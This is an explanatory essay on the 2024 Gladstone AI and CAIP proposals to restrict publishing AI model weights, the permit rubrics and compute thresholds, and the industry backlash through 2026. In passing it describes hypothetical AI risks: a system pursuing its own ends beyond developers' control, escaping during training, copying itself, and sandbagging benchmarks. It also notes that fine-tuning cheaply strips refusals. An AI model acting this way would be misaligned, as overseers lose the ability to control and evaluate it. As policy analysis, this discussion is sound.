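# The backlash against proposals to ban publishing AI model weights

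## Model weights and the 2024 proposals to restrict their publication

The weights of an AI model are the learned numbers that make it work. A large model has billions of them, and anyone with the file containing them can run and change the model. Some developers publish that file, while others keep it on their own servers and sell access to the model. In the spring of 2024, two small American organisations proposed that the United States restrict by law the publication of the most capable models' weights. The consultancy Gladstone AI suggested a ban, and the advocacy group Center for AI Policy (CAIP) suggested a permit system. Congress adopted neither plan, but the dispute over whether a government should stop a developer from giving a model away has continued.

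### Weights, open releases and compute

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers of weights, and produces a probability for every word fragment that could come next. The program that does this is fairly short, and many engineers know how to write it. The weights are the expensive part because a developer can find them only by training the model, which means running it over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusting each weight slightly to improve the predictions.

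Most people use a model through its developer's service, which runs the model on the company's computers and sends back only the answer. A model available only this way is a closed model. The company can log what users ask, screen questions and answers with separate filters, ban accounts, patch the model quickly or withdraw it. Users of an open-weight model can download the weights and run them on hardware of their choice, and the developer has none of those controls. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, named Meta, Google, Microsoft, Stability AI and Mistral among the developers that had released weights by 2024, though not always those of their most advanced models.

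Such models differ from open-source software, although people often call them open source. Open-source software comes as code that a programmer can read, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights. Developers also often publish the weights without the training data or the code that produced them, and some attach licences that forbid certain uses. Researchers can still do a great deal with the weights alone. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, identified more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that require access to the weights, which a company's service does not provide.

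Anyone who has the weights can also undo the developer's precautions, usually by fine-tuning. The California State Assembly, in its analysis of a 2024 bill called SB 1047, defines fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a trained model by exposing it to additional data. Developers use much the same kind of training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, so the refusals are encoded in the weights. Further training on examples in which the model complies makes the refusals fade, and takes far less data and computing than the original training. The filters that a company runs around a closed model don't prevent this, because someone running the weights at home doesn't have to install them.

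The developer also cannot recall the weights after publishing them. If a company finds a dangerous ability in a closed model months after launch, it can restrict that ability for every user at once, but if it has published the weights, it can only issue a better version and hope that people switch. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight models, identifies the central problem as nobody being able to contain a released model and others being able to bypass its safeguards. It also credits these models with enabling research and broadening access.

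A law aimed only at the most capable models needs a measure that works before anyone has tested the model. The usual choice is the amount of arithmetic that went into training, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. (The similar-looking FLOP/s is a chip's speed, in operations per second.) Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of word fragments in the training data

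Two of the six operations, a multiplication and an addition, apply a weight once to make a prediction. The other four or so calculate how that weight should change. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 2 trillion word fragments therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second would finish in about five weeks. The same chips would need nearly eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in SB 1047, which applied only if the computing also cost more than $100 million.

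Drafters have to decide which compute to count. CAIP's bill counted only the final training run, while California's later law on frontier models also counts compute used for fine-tuning and other modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025).

### Gladstone's Action Plan

Gladstone AI was a four-person company that briefed American officials on AI. The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who had earlier run an AI start-up, founded it with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official. Billy Perrigo, who obtained the company's report before publication, described the history of its government contract in TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* (March 11, 2024). In October 2022, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with chemical, biological and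 nuclear dangers, put out a tender for a report that could inform a decision on whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract, and the department commissioned the work in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out.

Harris, Harris and Beall spent thirteen months on *Defense in Depth* (2024) and spoke with more than 200 people. They list among these officials of the American, British and Canadian governments, major cloud providers, AI safety organisations, security and computing experts, and formal and informal contacts at the leading AI companies. Jeremie Harris said in GZERO's interview *Avoiding extinction* that the company had also sought out sceptics of AI risk, and that in workshops, experts on weapons of mass destruction from across the US government had tried to find fault with the recommendations. The State Department received the 247-page plan on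 February 26, 2024. The US government had paid for the plan but had not adopted it as policy, and a notice on the first page says that the views are not those of the department or the government.

The plan has five parts, called lines of effort. The first is a set of interim measures for the next one to three years: an observatory to follow developments in AI, temporary safety rules for developers, a task force to oversee those rules, and controls on the supply chain of advanced AI, including exports. The second would prepare the government for emergencies, and the third would fund safety research and standards. The fourth would turn the interim rules into law. Congress would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with the power to make rules and grant licences, and would make developers subject to civil and criminal liability. The fifth would extend the system internationally through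 treaties, an international agency and a supply-chain regime shared with allies.

The plan includes two limits on computing power. Above the lower limit, according to TIME, companies at the frontier of the industry would need the agency's permission to train and deploy a new model. Above the higher one, training would be illegal. The plan leaves both numbers to the agency, but suggests as an example that the upper limit could be just above the computing power used to train GPT-4 and Gemini, then the leading models of OpenAI and Google. The agency could raise that limit once developers had proved their newest systems safe, and lower it if existing models turned out to have dangerous abilities.

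These thresholds are based on what Harris and colleagues call the AI breakout timeline, the time an actor would need to train a system as good as the current best from scratch. Their illustrative regime aims to keep that time at 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions, so that governments have warning and can prepare. Limits on chips and training runs lengthen the breakout time, but publishing a model's weights cuts it to zero for everyone, because anyone who downloads them can skip the training. A plan based on this measure would therefore be hard to carry out without restricting the publication of weights.

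According to TIME, the plan said the authorities should "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of the weights of powerful models, for example under open-source licences, with jail time as a possible penalty. This recommendation is softer than the one on compute limits, which the plan asked Congress to enact. The plan's thirteen-page executive summary does not propose a publication ban. Its only remark on open models is that the AI supply chain is especially prone to proliferation where models are open-access.

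The general case for the plan rests on two dangers. One is weaponisation, since future systems might help people design and carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues its own ends and its developers cannot stop it. According to the plan, competition made both worse, because the first company to build a human-level system could expect most of the economic reward and had little immediate reason to spend on safety. The plan also questioned whether the companies could protect their models from theft. The Decoder's *Banning open source AI models* quotes its finding that many of the companies' own technical staff privately judged security too weak to withstand a sustained campaign by a sophisticated attacker. A developer cannot control stolen weights any more than published ones, though a thief may keep the file private.

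The Harrises gave more specific reasons for the recommendation on publishing. They told TIME they were swayed by how cheaply users could strip the safety guardrails from a model once they had its weights. A model could look safe on the day of release and become dangerous later in someone else's hands, and the release could not be reversed. Edouard Harris called open source "overall massively positive for the world" and said that the authors had spent a lot of time looking for ways to avoid such a measure. He told VentureBeat that open models bring real benefits for safety and security research, but that the risks come to outweigh them as models grow more powerful. He added that nobody yet knew how to determine how dangerous a person could make an open model, and that early controls would give time to learn, so that developers could later release larger open models safely.

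Much of this argument depends on developers being unable to test, before release, the worst that anyone could later do with a model. If they could, the government could allow the safe releases and stop the others, and it would matter much less that a release is irreversible. Without such a test, the case for a halt depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, and it supports a temporary halt that lasts until someone invents the test. The plan's list of options includes a criminal ban, which sounds more permanent than Edouard Harris's reasoning for it supports.

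Harris and colleagues wrote that some of their recommendations might be flawed and needed checking by experts, and that excessive regulation could harm innovation and competitiveness. They also recognized that their thresholds would become less effective as algorithms improved and a given ability took less computing power, and they conceded that controlling the spread of AI through compute might in time become impractical. To slow this, they suggested that the agency could explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, though they thought this might harm the American industry and prove unworkable.

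### CAIP's Responsible Advanced AI Act

CAIP was a nonpartisan group in Washington that worked on catastrophic risks from AI. It wrote what lobbyists call model legislation, a complete draft bill that members of Congress may adopt whole or in part. CAIP posted a page about the bill on March 11, 2024, the day Gladstone's report became public. The page, the Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), presents the bill as corresponding to Line of Effort 4 in Gladstone's plan. On it, CAIP called the plan comprehensive and thoughtful but said it did not necessarily agree with every suggestion. CAIP formally announced the bill on April 9.

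The two texts are broadly similar. Both provide for a licensing agency (with almost the same name), civil and criminal liability, and emergency powers. They differ on weights. CAIP's bill has no clause that outlaws publishing them, but it requires developers to get a permit for several things, including the weights of a dangerous model.

*RTFB*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), goes through the bill section by section and quotes its main definitions. The bill would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, whose head the President would appoint and the Senate would confirm. Senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a leading AI company in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. The agency would sort AI systems into four tiers of concern.

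| Tier | Which systems belong to it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | No capability likely to pose a major security risk; at first, any system below 10^24 FLOP in its final training run | Nothing |
| Medium concern | A small chance of acquiring such a capability; at first, any system at or above 10^24 FLOP that fits no higher tier | Register the training plan in advance and test every month |
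| High concern | At least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Obtain permits |
| Extremely high concern | For the agency to define within 12 months of the bill's passage | Meet special deployment rules, due within 30 months |

Monitoring starts at 10^24 FLOP, but exceeding that threshold does not by itself mean a system needs a permit. The developer of a medium-concern system tells the agency who is training it, where, for what purpose and with how much compute. If the system scores 80% on any of certain benchmarks in the monthly tests, the developer must stop training and report, because the system now counts as high-concern. The high-concern tier has no FLOP threshold of its own. A system can enter it just by being among the best in the world, on the ground that the threats from such systems are "not yet fully understood".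 For the top tier, the agency is to consider questions such as whether mathematical proofs show that the system is reliably aligned (that it pursues what its makers intend), and whether it is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction or to copy itself unaided.

A high-concern system needs four separate permits:

- The hardware permit covers one particular collection of machines, and a substantial addition requires a new application.
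- The training permit covers one system with the features its developer has declared in advance.
- The weights permit gives the right to possess one set of weights and no other.
- The deployment permit covers the final version of the model and a specified set of users.

The agency scores each application against a list of considerations for that kind of permit. For weights, it considers how dangerous they are and whether the applicant knows who its customers are, can prevent theft, and limits access to people with their own permits. For training, it considers the developer's forecast of what the system will be able to do, its explanation of why that is safe, and its plans for halting the run if the forecast is wrong. A separate provision requires the agency to weigh the risks and benefits of open-source systems and forbids it from automatically approving or rejecting them. Panels of three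 people, called AI Judges in the bill, decide within 60 days with the help of private technical evaluators. Rejected applicants can appeal to a board and then to the courts.

Several provisions reduce the burden on developers. Existing systems are exempt. Makers of specialised products such as self-driving cars, fraud detectors, weather forecasts and recommendation engines can use a fast-track form of less than two pages. Research projects and open-source developers pay no application fee.

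The bill's emergency powers are much broader. If AI creates a national security risk, the President can declare an emergency for up to a year, or longer with Congress's approval. During the emergency, the government can suspend permits, order precautions, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware and impose a general moratorium. It can also take any other action consistent with the bill that the agency's head thinks necessary against an imminent major security risk.

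The bill punishes the most serious offences with 10 to 25 years in prison. These felonies include defying an emergency order, training a system after the agency has refused a permit, knowingly breaking a permit's conditions, and lying on an application. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit, or deliberately lowering a model's benchmark score to escape scrutiny, is a misdemeanour punishable by six months to a year in prison. Developers also owe a civil duty of care and face strict liability, except for honest error, so an injured person need not prove carelessness. The bill explicitly states that developers cannot use a system being open source as a defence.

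Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), argued in the group's April announcement, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that private companies lack the right incentives to address the risk fully, and that leading developers had acknowledged this. He concluded that only federal law could make advanced AI development safe, and that the government must be ready to step in quickly in an emergency. He described the goal as AI safe enough for people to enjoy its benefits "without undermining humanity's future". His argument supports supervision in general more directly than it supports permits in particular. The bill's design supplies part of the case for permits, because its rubrics deal with harms that can occur before a product reaches any customer, such as the theft of weights or a system's escape during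 training, and penalties after the fact would come too late to prevent them.

The bill had no sponsor in Congress when it appeared, according to the news service Politico Pro, as quoted in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). CAIP offered the text to any congressional office that wanted to adapt it, and published a second model bill, the Responsible AI Act, in 2025.

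## When a permit rule amounts to a ban

Under CAIP's bill, a developer could apply for permission to publish a high-concern model, but supporters and critics disagreed about whether any application could succeed. They often misunderstood each other because "ban" can mean several things. A publication ban forbids releasing the weights of a defined class of models, whatever precautions the developer takes. A permit regime forbids training, holding or releasing such models without prior approval, so a developer with a good enough application may go ahead. A de facto ban does not mention open weights but sets conditions that no open-weight release can meet, such as a duty to be able to switch off every copy of a model.

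A law that sets up a permit process can still be a ban in effect. Gladstone wanted the authorities to consider a ban on publication. CAIP's bill was written as a permit regime, and the dispute was about whether it would amount to a ban in practice.

The effect of a permit rule depends largely on whether it covers releasing a model's weights or deploying the model in a product or service. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), an essay from the research lab Answer.AI about California's SB 1047, makes this distinction. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic deploy their main models but release few or none of them, so a rule about release puts little or no burden on these companies and may even help them against open competitors. The essay therefore recommends that legislators regulate deployment but not release. This would protect open developers, but it would not address the main concern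 of Gladstone and CAIP, which was that a developer can publish a dangerous model without deploying it and strangers will then deploy it. CAIP's bill covered both acts, with one permit for possessing weights and another for deployment.

### The open-source clause and the scoring rubrics

Section 8(k) of the bill requires the agency to decide on open-source frontier AI systems after "fairly considering both the risks and benefits". The main risk it lists is that such a system might be "difficult or impossible to remove from the market" if it later proved dangerous, and the benefits are those of voluntary, collaborative and transparent development. The clause also forbids automatic decisions, so the agency would have to put each application through all the rubrics. Taken alone, section 8(k) therefore rules out both a blanket ban and a blanket exemption.

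The bill's rubrics are harder for open models to satisfy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported most of the bill's core ideas, counted eight considerations in the deployment rubric.

The first item on the list is evidence that the system is "robustly aligned" under plausible conditions. A developer can test this for the model as released. But once the weights are public, the plausible conditions include someone retraining the model to drop its refusals, so Mowshowitz marked this item as failed.

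The applicant also needs a plan for tracing the system's use. The operator of a closed service can do this with accounts and logs. The developer of an open-weight model could ask for a name before each download, but the first person to get the file can pass it on. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, but copies were circulating freely within about a week.

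Another item is a plan to prevent use, access and reverse engineering in places without adequate AI safety laws. A company that hosts its model can block connections from a country, though not perfectly. If it publishes the weights, it can only use the licence to forbid people there from using them. Mowshowitz disliked this item even for closed models, because he thought a developer with adequate precautions should be able to have users anywhere.

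Two further items concern what happens after release. The developer must plan to stop later changes, such as fine-tuning and plug-ins, from making the system riskier, but many people want open weights so that they can make such changes. The developer must also be able to monitor the system and shut it down if necessary. Once the weights are published, the developer can delete the download page, but existing copies will still work.

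The last three considerations are whether the system could advance AI capabilities, whether it could survive, copy itself or spread unaided, and whether it poses direct catastrophic risks, such as help with bioweapons or hacking. These concern the system's own abilities, so an open model can do as well on them as a closed model with the same abilities.

An open-weight model therefore fails five of the eight, and Mowshowitz concluded that under any serious reading a high-concern model with open weights "must be illegal, period". In his view, anyone who starts from the premise that these models are dangerous and writes reasonable rubrics will get the same result, so he did not blame careless drafting. He thought the rubrics were bad only if there was no important risk to begin with. He thought a developer might still be able to share source code or training data. He also invited advocates of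 open weights to propose a way to achieve the bill's aims without such restrictions, and said that none had offered even the start of one.

The weights permit creates a similar difficulty, which Mowshowitz did not press. One of its criteria is limiting access to permit holders, but open publication would give the weights to many people without permits. Any of them who used the model could face the bill's misdemeanour charge.

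Still, his conclusion follows only if the agency treats these failures as disqualifying. The items are factors in a score, and the bill lets the agency set the passing score. If a model is in the high-concern tier only because it is close to the frontier, and tests find no dangerous ability, it could do well on the three items about the system itself. An agency head who valued open development could then cite section 8(k) and approve it.

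Other provisions make this less likely. If the agency decides not to require something on the list, it has to explain why. A reader commenting on *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, the forum copy of Mowshowitz's post, described the rulemaking section as a one-way ratchet because the agency could make permits harder to get almost at will, but had to make formal findings before making them easier. A court could set aside a stricter definition or scoring rule only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. The bill's text sets up a permit system, but for high-concern models it would probably have worked as a ban, with occasional exceptions if the head of the agency was sympathetic.

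### Which models the bill would have reached

This matters only for models in the high-concern tier. The rule of thumb of six operations per weight per word fragment shows how near Meta's open-weight models came to it. For Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion weights and which Meta trained on 2 trillion word fragments, the sum is:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

| Model | Released | Weights | Word fragments in training | Training FLOP | Against the 10^24 line |
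|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 16% below |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.3 times the line |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38 times the line |

Llama 2 70B would have started as a low-concern system, with no duties for its developer. Llama 3 70B has the same number of weights and needs roughly the same hardware to run, but Meta trained it on seven and a half times as much text, which alone puts it above the threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Any model trained on 15 trillion word fragments crosses that threshold if it has more than about 11 billion weights, and a compressed model of that size fits on one consumer graphics card. Mowshowitz thought the threshold should have been higher.

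Crossing that threshold would not have stopped Meta from publishing, because developers need permits only for models in the high-concern tier or above. The hardest test to apply for that tier is whether a model's capabilities are "at or very near the frontier".

It is unclear on which side of that boundary Llama 3.1 405B falls. Meta introduced it as the "first frontier-level open source AI model", which sounds like a description of a high-concern system. Three days after the release, the Center for AI Policy's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024) put its training at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and treated it as needing only registration and basic tests. According to that article, a full licence was required from 10^26 FLOP, about 2.6 times as much compute, so Meta could have published the model without asking anyone's permission. But the definition of high concern that Mowshowitz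 quotes contains no such number, and an official who relied on the words "very near the frontier" could have demanded four permits.

The bill exempts existing systems, so if Congress had passed it at the end of 2024, all three models would presumably have remained lawful. The exemption doesn't help the developer of the next model. As the leading companies advance, an open developer who stays well behind them can keep publishing larger models, as long as those models show no dangerous ability and stay below the benchmark limits. A developer who catches up needs a permit, which the rubrics make very hard to get.

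### The dispute over identifying users

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute think tank, attacked the bill in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. He wrote that open-source projects would have to verify and track the identities of all their users and make sure each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe (2024), in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, denied that the bill would force all open-source projects to track users. He pointed out that open-source projects would pay no application fees, and that regulators would have to apply the safety rules fairly, without disadvantaging open approaches.

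Green-Lowe is right that the bill would not have banned all open-source AI. Most open-source AI projects use far less than 10^24 FLOP in training and would have had no duties under the bill. The developer of a medium-concern model would have had to report on its training, but not on who downloaded it.

Chilson is much closer to the truth about high-concern models. The weights rubric includes knowledge of customers' real identities, and the deployment rubric includes traceability. These are scoring factors, so "must" is legally too strong, but an applicant who ignored them would start with two failures. Mowshowitz mocked the later parts of section 8(k) as, in effect, a test of whether a supposedly open system might be acceptable if it were not really open. A system that screened users for a legitimate interest would fit that description. Green-Lowe's reply does not address this case. A fee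 exemption does not help a developer who cannot identify its users, and only developers of closed models can comply with a tracing rule, even if the agency applies it equally to open ones.

The two men also disagreed about whether the bill would cover ordinary software. Chilson wrote that the new agency would govern a wide range of systems, including weather forecasting, and Green-Lowe answered that the bill explicitly exempted such benign systems. Weather forecasting qualifies for the bill's fast-track form, which is a light burden but not quite an exemption.

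### Gladstone's numbers

A second dispute over how to read Gladstone's plan concerned its compute thresholds. The full plan sorts models into four tiers, with boundaries at 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. A model could also enter the third tier by scoring 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The plan describes a leak of a third-tier model's weights as irreversible and a possible risk to national security, and it treats fourth-tier systems as too dangerous to develop for the time being. Under these thresholds, Llama 3 70B belongs to the third tier, and Meta could not lawfully have trained Llama 3.1 405B. TIME had described the plan's upper limit as just above the computing power used to train GPT-4, but an outside estimate put GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, above the highest boundary.

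Several readers, including the policy specialist Ben Brooks and Mowshowitz, took the figures as what Gladstone wanted. Mowshowitz liked the tiers but thought the numbers were far too low. He argued that a duty to protect weights and not release them should begin no lower than 10^25 FLOP, and more realistically at 10^26. He could not imagine a complete ban on training that started below 10^27.

Edouard Harris answered in a comment that all the numerical thresholds were "solely examples and not actual recommendations". He said they showed how a regulator could calculate consistent thresholds from the plan's principles, and that any fixed number might be out of date within months. He added that the report carried this warning in several places. In the executive summary, Harris and colleagues do call the regime an example and expect regulators to set and update their own thresholds. Mowshowitz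 accepted the correction, but replied that people would treat such numbers as a proposal anyway, so the warning should appear wherever a reader might see one on its own. He also thought that authors should pick examples they would choose if they had to choose today.

Harris's answer settles what the plan formally recommends, but it doesn't make the figures arbitrary, because they were derived from the plan's target of an 18-month breakout timeline. A regulator who adopted the same target and assumptions would arrive at similar limits, and one who chose much higher limits would be accepting a shorter warning time. Critics who thought the figures absurd also had reason to question the target.

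One participant in the discussion also argued for setting the thresholds low on purpose. They expected better algorithms to weaken any threshold, and thought a government was very unlikely to lower one once it was law. A limit meant to stop dangerous models several years from now might therefore have to exclude GPT-4 today. Another participant replied that a legal limit on FLOP would itself push researchers to get more out of each operation, making compute a worse measure of danger as the law came to depend on it.

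### Models that were already public

Safety advocates often told worried users of open models that they wanted to restrict only a handful of future systems, and that nobody had tried to ban the models people were using. In January 2024, two months before either plan became public, the blogger 1a3orn called this false and listed organisations whose proposed thresholds covered models already available for download.

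In comments to NTIA, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group separate from CAIP, suggested special rules for any system that used about 10^23 FLOP in training, had about 80 billion weights or scored above 70% on the MMLU exam. 1a3orn argued that these rules would effectively prevent open release and that they covered Llama 2. The claim about Llama 2 is mostly right. The versions with 13 billion and 70 billion weights work out to about 1.6 × 10^23 and 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, though the smallest, with 7 billion, falls just below the threshold. Some versions fine-tuned by other people also scored above 70% on MMLU.

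The Future Society, a think tank, proposed rules for models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP. Providers would have to monitor their models continuously and be able to withdraw them after deployment, requirements that would clearly amount to a ban on publishing the weights.

CAIP was also on the list. Its first proposals would have put Llama 2 under a new agency. In a later interview, the group said it was trying to use a scalpel, but it still placed models above 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or above 85% on MMLU, in a high-risk category that developers could not release openly. That category would have included Falcon 180B, an open-weight model from the United Arab Emirates trained with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, although 1a3orn acknowledged that an American law might not have applied to its developers. In July 2024, CAIP described a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, more than thirty times as high.

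Readers had raised the same problem with CAIP when it announced its launch. One noted that its threshold of a trillion word fragments covered nearly every Llama model. Another found 3,276 results for "Llama-2" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and asked whether each would need government review. CAIP's representative did not dispute that the threshold covered so many models. He replied that the threshold was the point at which the government gained the ability to say no, and that CAIP had deliberately set it well before the point of catastrophe.

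An agency with the power to refuse a model may also approve it, which is a fair reply to the accusation that CAIP wanted to outlaw every model above the threshold. The reply is weaker where approval depends on something an open developer cannot do. The exemption for existing systems in CAIP's later bill also addresses only part of 1a3orn's argument. It would have kept Llama 2 legal, but the argument was partly about what would have happened if such rules had been in force before Meta released it. Thousands of derived models and a good deal of safety research depended on that release.

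In 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gave a more sympathetic account of the advocates. It said that most AI safety organisations had stayed quietly neutral on open weights, and that the few whose policies were incompatible with them regarded the loss as collateral damage. Knowing that the harm is a side effect doesn't help a developer who is refused a permit, but it does affect what a compromise might look like, because a group that doesn't want to end open releases should be willing to drop the restriction if someone finds another way to control the danger. The essay also urged advocates to publicly admit the incidental damage. 1a3orn had complained in 2024 that they did the opposite, sending their detailed plans to officials and legislative staff while doing little to tell the public.

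## Who objected and how they organised

The organisations that fought limits on open weights wrote to the White House, NTIA and lawmakers in Brussels and California, who had far more influence over the rules than Gladstone, a four-person consultancy, or CAIP, a small advocacy group. Few responded to Gladstone or CAIP by name, and the campaign had begun before either group's plan existed.

### Direct reactions to the two plans

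Few recorded objections address the proposals themselves. Neil Chilson directly attacked CAIP's bill in an article for Reason. Zvi Mowshowitz liked the structure of Gladstone's plan but thought its compute thresholds were far too low. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt Gladstone's limit on training, though this was more a forecast than an objection. Much of the rest is comments from forum readers. The documented opposition from Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Hugging Face and EleutherAI is mostly to restrictions in general.

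The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz later published its own history of the period in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026). The history covers a licensing proposal from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, California's SB 1047 and the demands of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. It doesn't mention Gladstone's plan or CAIP's bill, so the firm probably didn't regard them as the main threat.

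When Gladstone's plan became public on March 11, 2024, NTIA was collecting comments for a report to the President on open weights. The deadline was March 27, so organisations that wanted to influence federal policy had good reason to spend the next two weeks on NTIA. CAIP did not formally announce its bill until April, after the deadline. Several submissions argue against the kind of rule that Gladstone and CAIP wanted, but they were written to answer NTIA's questions.

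### What each group stood to lose

A permit regime would have immediately affected companies that host models. Under CAIP's bill, a site such as Hugging Face would presumably have needed a separate weights permit for every high-concern model it stored. GitHub (2024), Microsoft's code-sharing site, which then had more than 100 million developers, asked NTIA to regulate finished AI systems instead of models. It also asked for public funding for evaluation research and for society's resilience to misuse. In its view, the evidence on marginal risk (the danger a published model adds beyond closed models, search engines and books) did not justify restrictions.

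GitHub conceded that individuals and non-state groups, unlike governments, might be unable to build such a model themselves and so could benefit from a published one. It also pointed out that a file on the internet stays obscure until platforms help people find it, and suggested that monitoring this could guide precautions. That would give regulators an option short of a ban, but it would not stop a determined group from sharing the file because, as GitHub noted, people also share models through decentralised networks.

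EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that trains and publishes language models, had less reason to worry about its own releases. Its best-known model, GPT-NeoX-20B, took less than a tenth of the 10^24 FLOP to train at which CAIP's proposed monitoring would have begun. But its researchers would have lost access to other developers' weights, which they need to study the inner workings of capable models.

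Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies that publish models, including Mistral, and in many start-ups that build on them. Ramaswamy and Perault asked the government to praise open models publicly, buy them, fund research on them and give start-ups cheap computing. They also wanted enforcers to pursue people who misuse a general-purpose tool rather than its maker. They argued that the early hostility had discouraged open development and helped China take the lead in it. It is plausible that the hostility discouraged small developers who were choosing a business model, but Ramaswamy and Perault gave no measurement of the effect, and Meta published its largest Llama model in July 2024, while California was still debating SB 1047.

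Meta had the most at stake among the large companies, because its Llama models were the American open-weight models closest to the frontier. It earned its money from advertising, so it could give weights away without losing its main source of income, and it benefited when outsiders improved the tools around them. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, worried that doomsday talk was helping people who wanted to ban open-source research, according to The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed*.

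The Abundance Institute and the Cato Institute, both libertarian-leaning think tanks, had no models to publish. They opposed requiring developers to get the government's permission before releasing software, and preferred that the law deal with harmful conduct. A better scoring rubric might have satisfied Meta, but it would not have resolved the think tanks' objection.

Civil-liberties and public-interest groups made more limited requests. In the Open Source Initiative's *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024), the signers said they had a wide range of perspectives on openness but agreed that it was vital to making AI trustworthy. They warned that export controls on models could harm economic growth, democratic values and people's safety, and asked to comment publicly if the Commerce Department proposed any. Some of these groups also argued that published weights are a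 form of speech.

### The joint statements of 2023

Hosts and developers had already worked together on the European Union's AI Act. In July 2023, GitHub, Creative Commons, Open Future and others sought changes to the Act, which they expected to pass. They asked European lawmakers to make requirements proportionate to the type of model, to clarify that hobbyists and researchers who use open models are not engaged in commerce, and to allow limited real-world testing, according to Akin Gump's *Technology Organizations Address Open-Source Development in EU AI Act* (2023).

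Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published its Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness on October 31, 2023, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More than 70 people signed it initially, including LeCun, the computer scientist Andrew Ng and the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. They called for openness, transparency and broad access to become a global priority. They acknowledged that people could abuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary ones, and that public scrutiny generally made technology safer. They proposed no particular law, which made it easier for people who disagreed about regulation to sign.

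The investors' letter to President Biden, which Andreessen Horowitz led in early November, responded to the executive order on AI he had signed on October 30. The order introduced the category of "dual-use foundation model", which included models with at least tens of billions of weights that performed well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Partners at the firm, LeCun and executives of technology companies objected that this definition was too broad. They feared that small companies would have to meet reporting duties suited to the largest ones, and asked the administration to protect open-source AI.

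They had a stronger case against the definition than against the order's immediate effect. The order did not require a permit to publish, and its reporting duty for general models started at 10^26 FLOP until the Commerce Department set other limits. Even Llama 3.1 405B, released the following summer, did not reach that threshold. But the order also directed the Commerce Department to study open weights, and nobody knew then that NTIA would advise against restricting them.

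On December 5, 2023, Meta and IBM founded the AI Alliance with more than 50 members, including the chip makers AMD and Intel, Hugging Face, Stability AI, the Linux Foundation, NASA, and universities such as Yale and Berkeley. The members planned to develop tests and safety tools, support open models in many languages, help more kinds of chips run AI, and explain AI's benefits and risks to the public and policymakers. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Nvidia did not join. Members agreed to do technical work together, a bigger commitment than signing a letter, but the alliance was too broad to assume that every member opposed permits.

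### Kimi K3 and the letters of July 2026

The objectors of 2023 defended the right of mostly American and European developers to publish model weights. By the summer of 2026, many American companies were using models published by Chinese developers, and the US government was considering how to discourage this. One tool was the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply with certain goods and technology. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

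In mid-July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. It has 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active at a time, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Moonshot acknowledged that the best closed models were still better overall. But K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tests, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*.

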